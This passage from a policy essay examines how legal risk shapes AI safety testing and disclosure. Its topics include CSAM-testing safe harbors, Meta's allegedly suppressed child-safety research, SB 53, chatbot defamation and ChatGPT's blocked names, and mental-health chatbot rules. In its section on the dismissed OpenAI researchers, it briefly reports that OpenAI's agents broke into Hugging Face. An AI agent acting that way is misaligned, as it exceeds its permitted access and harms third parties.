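Pfefferkorn prefers a short federal statute with a tightly limited safe harbor. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, but a later administration could withdraw the letter, as it could the 2022 policy on security research. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but this would not work for large numbers of testers. After the Grok episode, Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress to act. OpenAI has also called for a safe harbor for good-faith testing,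 which would protect the company but also make it harder for it to blame the law if its safeguards failed.

The bills before Congress address related problems. In July 2025, senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would give companies limited protection from liability if they follow voluntary federal guidelines for removing CSAM from training data. In *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Senator Cornyn's office (2025) cited Stanford researchers who had found more than 3,000 entries of likely CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many leading image models. The bill's protection does not extend to testing the images a model produces.

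Cleaning the training data may not make a model safe, so developers still need to check it. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary work in which researchers filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with another and produce, for instance, a child wearing glasses.

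The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which U.S. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require providers to assess child-safety risks before they offer a chatbot to children. It would also forbid them to knowingly or recklessly offer one that depicts CSAM. If it became law, developers would have more reason to test their models, and the ban on making the images would become a bigger obstacle to that testing.

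Congress is at least willing to consider narrow exceptions for people who handle CSAM lawfully. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the Senate sent to the House in May 2026, would protect approved cloud companies from lawsuits and criminal charges when they store the material for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). Those companies would work under contract to a public agency, whereas an AI developer would be testing its own product. Pfefferkorn said some people on Capitol Hill see protection for testers as a favour to big technology companies that they think should be punished.

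### The case against an exception

If the law made an exception for testing, someone caught with AI-made abuse images could claim to have been testing a model, and police would have to disprove it. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, while Britain plans to approve testers in advance. Both approaches would make such a claim easy to check, but they would exclude independent researchers such as Boucher. Under Pfefferkorn's proposal, the developer would also choose who could test its models and could forbid them to publish their findings.

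A test can also harm children who never agreed to be part of it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page with links to models that could depict 128 named victims. Testing one of those models could create new abuse images of a real child, and any that the company kept could leak in a data breach. The people who review the images may suffer too. Supporters of an exception can reply that a few images under strict control are better than the many that the public might make with an untested model, but this holds only if the company fixes what it finds. Britain could make that a condition of approval.

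Some opponents may ask why anyone needs to create the images when indirect tests are available. Thorn reasons that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can combine the two. A developer can therefore recognise the danger lawfully and remove one of those abilities. This is a good reason to expect developers to act without waiting for a safe harbor, particularly if their product doesn't need to depict nudity. But indirect tests show only what a model could produce, not whether its filters would stop a determined user. Redmiles's result also casts doubt on whether developers can fully remove an ability. The case for an exception is strongest for general-purpose models that keep both abilities and rely on filters.

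### How Britain could find out whether it worked

Once the scheme opens, the Home Office could publish how many organisations apply and are approved, whether they are developers, charities or academics, and how long approval takes. It would also need to know how many models they test, how many tests happen before release, and whether developers fix the problems found. Some companies already test by indirect methods, so the Home Office would need a baseline. It could ask each applicant what it had tested in the previous two years and which tests its lawyers had stopped.

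Counts of abuse material found online would be a poor measure of the testing scheme's success. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Offenders often use freely available models that they can modify on their own computers, so the total could keep rising even if approved testing made commercial models much safer. Comparing similar models from developers that joined the scheme and developers that didn't would be a better measure, although developers that volunteer are probably more careful to begin with.

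If few developers apply, that would suggest that fear of prosecution wasn't the main thing holding them back, although high fees, strict conditions or the risk of charges in the United States could also put them off. The Home Office should therefore ask companies that don't apply why.

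## Safety findings inside AI companies

Even when a company can lawfully test its own product, the record of what it finds may hurt it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. If people sue over a harm that the company's researchers had described, the description can help prove that managers knew about it.

Companies can protect some of this material by involving their lawyers. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of discovery, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A cautious lawyer may suggest vaguer wording or advise against doing the study.

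### When it pays not to know

American law often treats a company more harshly if it knew about a danger. Punitive damages, which juries add to punish a defendant, usually require proof that the defendant knew of a risk or consciously disregarded it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers a general-audience website only if the operator actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

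A hypothetical example shows how this can discourage research. Suppose a new feature has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, it will cause $40 million of damage, but the company will pay only $20 million because some victims won't sue. If documents show that the company knew, it will pay $60 million. Redesigning the feature would cost $30 million.

A company that never studies the feature expects to pay 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. A company that studies it and finds the harm will redesign it for $30 million rather than pay $60 million, so its expected cost is 20% of $30 million, or $6 million. Even if the study is free, the company expects to save $2 million by not doing it. Without the study, users miss a redesign that would prevent $40 million of damage for $30 million if the feature is harmful.

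Keeping the study out of court wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would then find the harm and pay the $20 million rather than spend more on the redesign. The company would be better off studying the feature if courts charged it $60 million for harm it should have discovered, whether or not it had. Not studying it would then cost an expected $12 million. Negligence liability does depend on what a company should have known, but punitive damages usually don't.

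Companies have the strongest reason to avoid studying risks that are expensive to fix. If the redesign cost only $10 million, the company would still want to know about the harm.

### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

The most detailed allegations of this kind concern Meta's virtual-reality headsets, not an AI model. In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, alleging that the company's lawyers had blocked or altered research on harm to children. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee and then answered written questions.

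In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) wrote that lawyers had ruled out entire studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta. The lawyers' involvement grew after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Sattizahn wrote that lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published at Meta after the leak. According to the news report *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, Meta suggested to researchers at the time that they could bring lawyers into sensitive projects so that privilege would cover their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

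Cayce Savage was the only researcher on Meta's headset team who specialised in young users. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage wrote that lawyers rejected a study of the harms children were experiencing. Savage turned to public app reviews for evidence instead. When Meta planned to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, Savage asked to do research with children aged 10 to 12, but the lawyers never allowed it.

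Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It also said that research leaders decided which studies to pursue, and that its lawyers only gave advice and never edited results.

The main allegation concerns what researchers could ask and report, which the figure of 180 doesn't measure. Savage also pointed out that Meta had approved a project on checking users' ages and then not carried it out. Meta said its research leaders dropped the project because the company was already developing other tools, but Savage said the parental controls in question were public before the project was approved. The two accounts of who controlled the research may differ less than they appear to. Savage wrote that research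 leaders repeatedly told the team to defer to the lawyers. If so, the leaders could formally make every decision while the lawyers had the final say. The two sides contradict each other about whether lawyers edited results, and Congress has the documents that might settle it.

Another dispute concerns an interview in Germany, in which a mother and her elder son talked about a younger child's experiences in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that Meta erased the data on harm to the child. Meta did not confirm the deletion, but said that privacy laws require companies to delete information collected from under-13s without a parent's verifiable consent. The researchers replied that neither COPPA nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied, because they had not interviewed the child or recorded identifying details, and that the mother had consented anyway. They had a strong case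 on COPPA, which concerns information collected online from children, but were too confident about the GDPR, which covers information about any identifiable person, whoever provides it. A cautious lawyer could have worried in good faith about the recording, so uncertainty about the rule may have contributed to the alleged deletion.

Fear of scandal, rather than of lawsuits, could also explain Meta's behavior. Savage was told that the new process would protect researchers if their work leaked, and a leak can cause a scandal without a lawsuit. But Savage also recalled lawyers saying that the purpose was to reduce risk to Meta. The pattern fits the calculation above, in which companies avoid studying what is expensive to fix. Sattizahn said a research director had told him that Meta would probably have to remove many accounts if it had better data on ages.

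In July 2026, Senator Grassley, who had received some of the disclosures, wrote to Meta about an allegation that it had fired two of the anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with the Senate (Grassley, 2026). If the allegation is true, the firings could discourage other employees more than any advice about wording would.

No comparable set of documents has emerged from an AI developer. But these companies have similar incentives, because they face lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm in which their own test results could become evidence. How courts will treat those results is still unclear.

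### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Companies can also silence their staff through ordinary confidentiality rules. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

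The three researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to the way Korbak communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

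The three feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had chilled a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation into a breach of clear policies.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share information for safety reasons and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce that rule in good faith while frightening others who deal with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or which procedure they should have followed. Employees have to guess what they can safely tell METR unless the company has explained it internally. The effect could be like that of a vague law, although the unclear rule is the company's own.

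The letter is a prediction by people who had just lost their jobs, and nobody has shown that another employee kept quiet as a result. METR published its detailed report on the break-in in late August, before the dismissals, so the dismissals can't have suppressed it. A better test would be whether METR's later investigators get less candid answers, which METR could report if its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

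### The reported request to pause code-breaking research

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. AI companies had privately told the government that some encryption now in use was weaker than people had thought. The next day the New York Times reported that, weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

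Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had paused too, and one of them said Anthropic had held back since October. Both said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

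In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They said they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had since restricted access to the findings and were consulting officials on what to disclose and when. They also said they were not publishing their methods and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

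The companies have therefore acknowledged withholding details, but the evidence that they stopped research comes from anonymous sources. On 30 November, Anthropic published findings on another type of encryption, which is hard to reconcile with a complete halt since October unless it had finished that work earlier.

Withholding details is easier to defend than stopping research. If the companies published a working method now, attackers could use it before banks and websites changed their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish changing their own systems until the first half of 2027. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts this kind of caution but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that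 nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without that interest would make the same argument.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work. But the joint statement OpenAI signed cites Goldwasser's warning that slowing research won't stop adversaries, which suggests the companies were uneasy about a pause.

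The harm from a pause depends largely on how soon a rival could find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead. But the general gap between models is a poor guide to how long a rival would need to find a particular mathematical flaw. A pause of a few weeks could still make sense while officials assess a discovery that might leak, but it becomes harder to justify as it continues, because defenders also need to know which other systems are weak.

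If the reports are accurate, official pressure rather than an unclear AI statute held back lawful research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders can't challenge a request whose terms they haven't seen. The government could help by putting the request in writing, limiting it to particular systems and setting an end date, even if it kept the technical details secret.

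### What California makes developers publish

Disclosure laws are meant to counter these pressures. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has its strictest requirements for companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but generally have to explain why.

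The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, which doesn't have to release those reports in response to public records requests. This exemption removes one reason for companies to keep quiet, although a plaintiff can still demand a company's own copy of a report.

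SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the company retaliates, they can sue.

SB 53's list of protected recipients for employee concerns does not include independent evaluators. An OpenAI employee who took concerns to METR would have no obvious protection under the law, whereas one who took the same concerns to the attorney general might. Much of Meta's headset research would also fall outside SB 53, because harassment of children, however serious, is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California could add approved evaluators to the list and still let companies protect trade secrets.

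### Whether the penalties make developers say less

The law's penalties could discourage candor. A developer largely chooses what to promise in its framework, but it can face a penalty for breaking a promise. Lawyers may therefore prefer a promise to "consider appropriate measures," which a company can hardly break, to a promise to halt a release if a model passes a stated score on a weapons test. They may also cut details from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, because the attorney general could call any extra claim misleading.

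SB 53's penalty is probably too small to have much effect on its own. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the good-faith exception protects honest mistakes. Leaving things out can also be risky, because a half-truth can mislead. Developers probably face a greater risk from shareholders and customers who quote their published statements in lawsuits, but that risk existed before the law.

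Research on financial disclosure suggests that fear of lawsuits can affect what companies disclose. In 2001, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson reported that American technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress gave forecasts some protection from shareholder lawsuits in 1995. In 2009, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them. Neither study concerned safety findings. Companies also like to publish good forecasts, so protection from lawsuits might do less to encourage them to publish bad news about an AI model.

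Nobody appears to have measured whether system cards became more or less informative after SB 53 took effect. The closest thing to a baseline is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, before the law was in force. Part of the drop may come from changes in the questions and the companies included. But if openness was already declining, a further drop in 2026 would not show that SB 53 was the cause, and a steady score might mean the law had helped.

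OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in while SB 53 was in force and invited METR to investigate, so the law's penalties did not stop it from publishing damaging information. But this is weak evidence about less visible failures, because Hugging Face was the victim and could have revealed the break-in itself.

A useful study would compare the same developers' system cards from 2025 and 2026, counting failed tests, numerical results and firm commitments separately. Page counts would be a poor measure because lawyers can add pages of caveats. Developers below SB 53's revenue threshold could serve as a comparison group because the law requires much less of them. The EU's transparency duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, which would make SB 53's effects harder to isolate. Researchers would also need to ask staff confidentially what their lawyers had told them not to test.

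## False statements about named people: blocked names and the withdrawal of Gemma

Anyone can notice when a chatbot stops at a particular name, but outsiders can't notice a safety study that a company never ran. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found several names that made the chatbot stop. A year later, Google removed its Gemma model from one of its websites after the model invented a sexual-misconduct allegation against a US senator. Both companies had reason to worry about defamation law, though neither said that was why it acted.

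### Who is at fault when a model invents a crime

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant communicated the statement to a third party and was at fault. If the plaintiff is a private person, fault usually means carelessness. Under the Sullivan test, public officials and public figures have to show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Australian law is more favorable to plaintiffs, because the publisher generally has to prove that the statement was true.

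The American tests depend on the speaker's state of mind. A language model produces likely sequences of words, and can generate an accusation and an imaginary newspaper article to support it that nobody at the company has written, read or believed. In *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tenzer notes that AI is not a legal person and considers the liability of the people and companies that create these systems or repeat their output. Developers know that their models sometimes make things up, but usually don't know about a particular falsehood until someone complains. Courts have to decide whether that general knowledge is enough.

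Courts also have to decide whether a private chat counts as publication. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, the company described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms that make users responsible for the output. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, according to Knowing Machines (2024).

If a model repeats a false accusation after the victim has complained to the developer, the victim can argue that the developer was reckless. Engineers can't reliably delete one falsehood from a trained model, but they can easily stop an app from displaying a name.

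### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In the last week of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, even when their names came up in an unrelated conversation. By early December OpenAI had unblocked Mayer's name, but Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names that still triggered the error.

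| Name | Known history with OpenAI | Did ChatGPT block the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened a libel suit in 2023 | Yes |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Complained publicly in 2023, never sued | Yes |
| Guido Scorza, Italian lawyer | Wrote in 2023 about using EU law to delete his data | Yes |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | No known complaint | Yes |
| David Faber, television anchor | No known complaint | Yes |
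| David Mayer, a name many people share | No known complaint | Yes, until early December 2024 |
| Mark Walters, radio host | Sued for libel in 2023 | No |

Hood's case is the best documented. He had exposed bribery at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, but ChatGPT described him as one of the guilty. Hood told The Courier, a newspaper in Victoria, that after his lawyers wrote to OpenAI and he took the story to the press, the company corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error. These changes reduced the damages he could expect, and he decided a trial costing tens of thousands of dollars wasn't worth it. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. Both accounts may be accurate, and in both OpenAI changed its product after a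 legal threat.

The explanations for the other blocked names are mostly inference. Turley fits the same pattern, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza's name may have been blocked because of data protection law. The GDPR lets people ask companies to correct or erase information about them, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI answered his request by blocking his name. If so, the company was trying to comply with a law that applied to it, though American journalists got the error too. Nobody has explained why Zittrain's and Faber's names were blocked. 404 Media tested whether the blocks were related to the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which cites articles by Turley and Zittrain, but the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit caused no error.

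ChatGPT still discussed Walters while he was suing OpenAI, which suggests that the company was not simply blocking its legal opponents.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The company wouldn't discuss individual cases. The same tool could also have flagged Zittrain or Faber by mistake. Techdirt argued that hard-coded blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats. That is a plausible incentive for OpenAI, but it doesn't show why the company blocked these names.

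Ars Technica found that the blocks did not affect OpenAI's programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to its models. The model could therefore still write about these people. ChatGPT also deleted answers it had already partly displayed, which suggests that a separate filter in the app was checking the text. OpenAI did not say why it left the API alone. Possible reasons are that developers would have been angry if their products had failed when certain names came up, and that people who look themselves up and complain are much more likely to be using the app.

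### Who lost an answer

Blocking names withheld true information as well as false. Anyone who asked about Hood in December 2024 learned nothing about his whistleblowing. Wilding (2024), in *Test case tanks*, had noted ten months earlier that the newer model no longer repeated the accusation against him, so OpenAI's block seems to have outlasted the error it was meant to stop.

People who shared a blocked name had done nothing to attract OpenAI's attention. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Wall Street Journal that companies need ways to tell people with the same name apart.

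The people blocked also objected. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, described the choice as being either falsely seen as a felon or not seen at all, but he did not think OpenAI was retaliating. Ted Rall, a political cartoonist, thought it was, in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*. He had written in 2023 that ChatGPT had libelled him, and by April 2025 it would not answer questions about him. A published complaint also puts a company on notice, so the block can be explained without retaliation.

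It isn't clear whether the filter still exists. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, got the error for Turley in April 2025, at about the time Rall described his, and no later test appears to have been published. By mid-2026 OpenAI was letting anyone, with or without an account, ask it to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if they believed it was inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. This procedure gives the person concerned a say, which neither Turley nor Zittrain had.

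### Why Google withdrew Gemma

Gemma is a family of small, open models that developers can download and run on their own computers. Until 31 October 2025, people could also try it in a browser on Google's AI Studio, a website for developers. That day Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a letter to Google's chief executive. Someone had asked Gemma whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, and the model had made up an allegation involving a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn's campaign was in 1998, and the links Gemma supplied led to error pages and unrelated articles. Blackburn called the answer "an act of defamation".

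Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within hours. It said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool". Developers could still use Gemma through the API, according to a TechCrunch article that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reprinted (*ICYMI in TechCrunch*, 2025).

Google's explanation has some merit. A small model is a poor source of facts about individuals, and people are more likely to ask casual questions on a web page than through an API. But the product didn't become less suitable for the public in the week before 31 October. One of Google's vice presidents had already told Blackburn at a Senate hearing that hallucinations, the invented statements that models produce, were a known issue.

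Political pressure, or the publicity that came with it, is the most likely reason that Google acted when it did. Fear of a libel judgment doesn't explain the timing, because the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google earlier that month over false accusations by its models, including Gemma, and Google had left the model on the site. The accusations against Starbuck were at least as serious as those against Blackburn, and both of them would probably have to prove actual malice. Google acted only after it received a letter from Blackburn, a senator who had already questioned the company in public.

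The liability and product explanations help account for what Google removed. A company that keeps a model away from casual users can argue that the remaining readers know it makes mistakes, and a Georgia court had accepted a similar argument five months earlier. Google's statement on X about Gemma's intended users would also be useful in court.

The public lost little from the removal. Developers who had tried Gemma in a browser lost that convenience, both for questions about senators and for harmless uses such as summarising text. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) described the change as a pause until safeguards improved, but Google gave no date for a return in its statement. No statute or court order required the withdrawal, so a clearer libel law might not have prevented it.

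### What the courts have decided

The Georgia case arose when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT wrongly said that Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, suspected a mistake and confirmed it within 90 minutes.

In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the company's warnings and knew that ChatGPT could invent things, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice. He also admitted that he had suffered no damages. The judge rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make errors is negligent in itself, because a developer would then be liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took.

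Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considered the claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. He also objected to judging OpenAI by industry standards, because OpenAI largely sets them. AEI, an American think tank, argued that the result encourages companies to warn users about errors. But a warning doesn't help the victim if the reader ignores it.

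Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger complaint than Walters because it can point to readers who believed a false statement and acted on it. Its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the state attorney general had pursued the company over deceptive sales, which had never happened. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and seeks more than $100 million. Google said it had fixed the error quickly, but PPC Land reported that a search was still producing a similar claim on 11 November 2025. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

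On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed Starbuck's suit against Google to proceed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and they settled within four months, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026).

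Starbuck says Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and that he learned this from the chatbot itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) treats this as a theory for proving actual malice. The chatbot's statement is weak proof, because a model that generates false criminal records can also generate a false account of its own programming. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged documents.

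A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026. It held Google directly liable for an AI Overview that had wrongly linked a publishing business to subscription scams, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The judges rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI answers. They also found that such statements have no free-speech protection because they come from an algorithm, Security Management reported. Google said it would appeal. The order is an interim injunction, which German courts can grant without finding that the publisher of a statement was careless, so the decision leaves open how an American court would treat fault.

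### Whether clearer law has reduced blocking

Nobody has counted how many names chatbots block, so it is unknown whether blocking changed after the rulings. The last published tests of ChatGPT's filter came a month before the Walters decision. Google withdrew Gemma five months after that decision, even though it favoured developers.

The rulings might not reduce blocking even if everyone understood them. The Georgia court gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to prevent false statements, and a name filter is such an effort. The Munich injunction forbids Google to repeat particular claims, with fines of up to about $285,000 for violations. Google might decide the safest way to obey is to show no AI summary about those publishers. Clear liability could therefore produce more blocking than uncertain liability, though the blocks would cover only people and companies that had complained.

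In the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026), Zittrain predicted that developers will say they can't afford to run their models if they are liable for everything the models produce. Social media companies once made the same argument. The blocked names, one of which was his own, show that a developer can take the cheaper option of keeping the model running and dropping the subjects that cause trouble.

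Researchers could measure how much users lose to those blocks by matching people who have publicly complained about false answers with similar people who haven't, then putting the same questions about them to a company's app and its API. Blocks that appear only in the app, and mostly for people who complained, would suggest that the complaints caused them. The API's answers would show which statements the app's users were missing and how many of those were false.

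### What a crude block protects

False accusations can seriously harm people who have no public platform to correct them. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered his children and gone to jail (Smith, 2025, *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*). Holmen complained, but someone in his position can't count on winning a lawsuit. He would need to find out who else had seen the answer, and Hood's experience suggests what a case against a foreign company might cost. Blocking Holmen's name would protect him immediately and free of charge.

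Suppose users ask a chatbot about a private person 1,000 times a year, and one answer in a hundred invents a crime. Blocking the person's name prevents ten false accusations but also withholds 990 other answers, most of which users could replace with an ordinary web search. If one of the ten readers is an employer, the block is probably worth it. The balance changes for a mayor, because voters have a stronger claim to the 990 answers and a mayor can reply in public, and it changes again when thousands of people share the name.

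A better protection than blocking a name would be for a chatbot to decline to say that someone has committed a crime unless it has found a reliable source for the claim, while still answering questions about the person's work. This is harder than blocking a name, because the system has to recognise an accusation and check that the source supports it. The Munich court found that the sources cited in Google's summary did not support its claims. Until systems can do this dependably, a company could at least tell users when it has blocked a name, and let the person concerned request the block or have it lifted.

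## Mental-health and medical chatbots

When a mental-health chatbot closes, people can lose something they talked to every night. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that about 1.5 million people had used according to the blog post *The Woebot Obituary*, shut down in June 2025. In August another chatbot, Ash, stopped accepting users in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy. Legal rules contributed to both losses, but it is much less clear that uncertainty about the rules did.

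### Why Woebot closed

Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and question unhelpful thoughts, and it replied from scripts that people had written in advance. A company generally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software as a medical treatment. In 2021 the FDA gave a Woebot product for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sales. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the app would close on 30 June.

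Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), a reporter at the health-news site STAT, that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were to blame. Woebot also wanted to add generative AI, but the FDA had given developers no guidance on how to test products built on large language models.

Of Woebot's regulatory problems, only the lack of guidance was a matter of uncertainty. The company had struggled with the cost of authorisation before it tried to add generative AI, and clearer guidance would not have made clinical trials cheap. The FDA did not order the app to close. Woebot had offered it without a prescription for years, and probably needed authorisation for the products that were meant to bring in money.

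Competition may also have hurt Woebot. By 2025 ChatGPT could hold an open conversation about almost anything, while Woebot followed a script, and a founder has a reason to blame a regulator rather than the product. But regulation affected the competition too. OpenAI could let ChatGPT discuss anxiety without FDA authorisation because it didn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment, so the regulatory burden fell on Woebot, which wanted to prove its chatbot worked.

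Other founders have left for different reasons. Joe Braidwood closed the therapy chatbot Yara AI after deciding it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025).

### What Illinois banned

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

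The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" could cover a great deal. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, asks whether it includes meditation apps, mood-tracking journals, or a general chatbot that responds kindly to a worried user. The act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, which probably protects a meditation guide, but it does not specify whether a chatbot's replies qualify.

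The size of the fine is also hard to predict, because it is unclear whether the act counts violations by product, user or conversation. If it counts them by conversation, a thousand conversations could cost a company $10 million.

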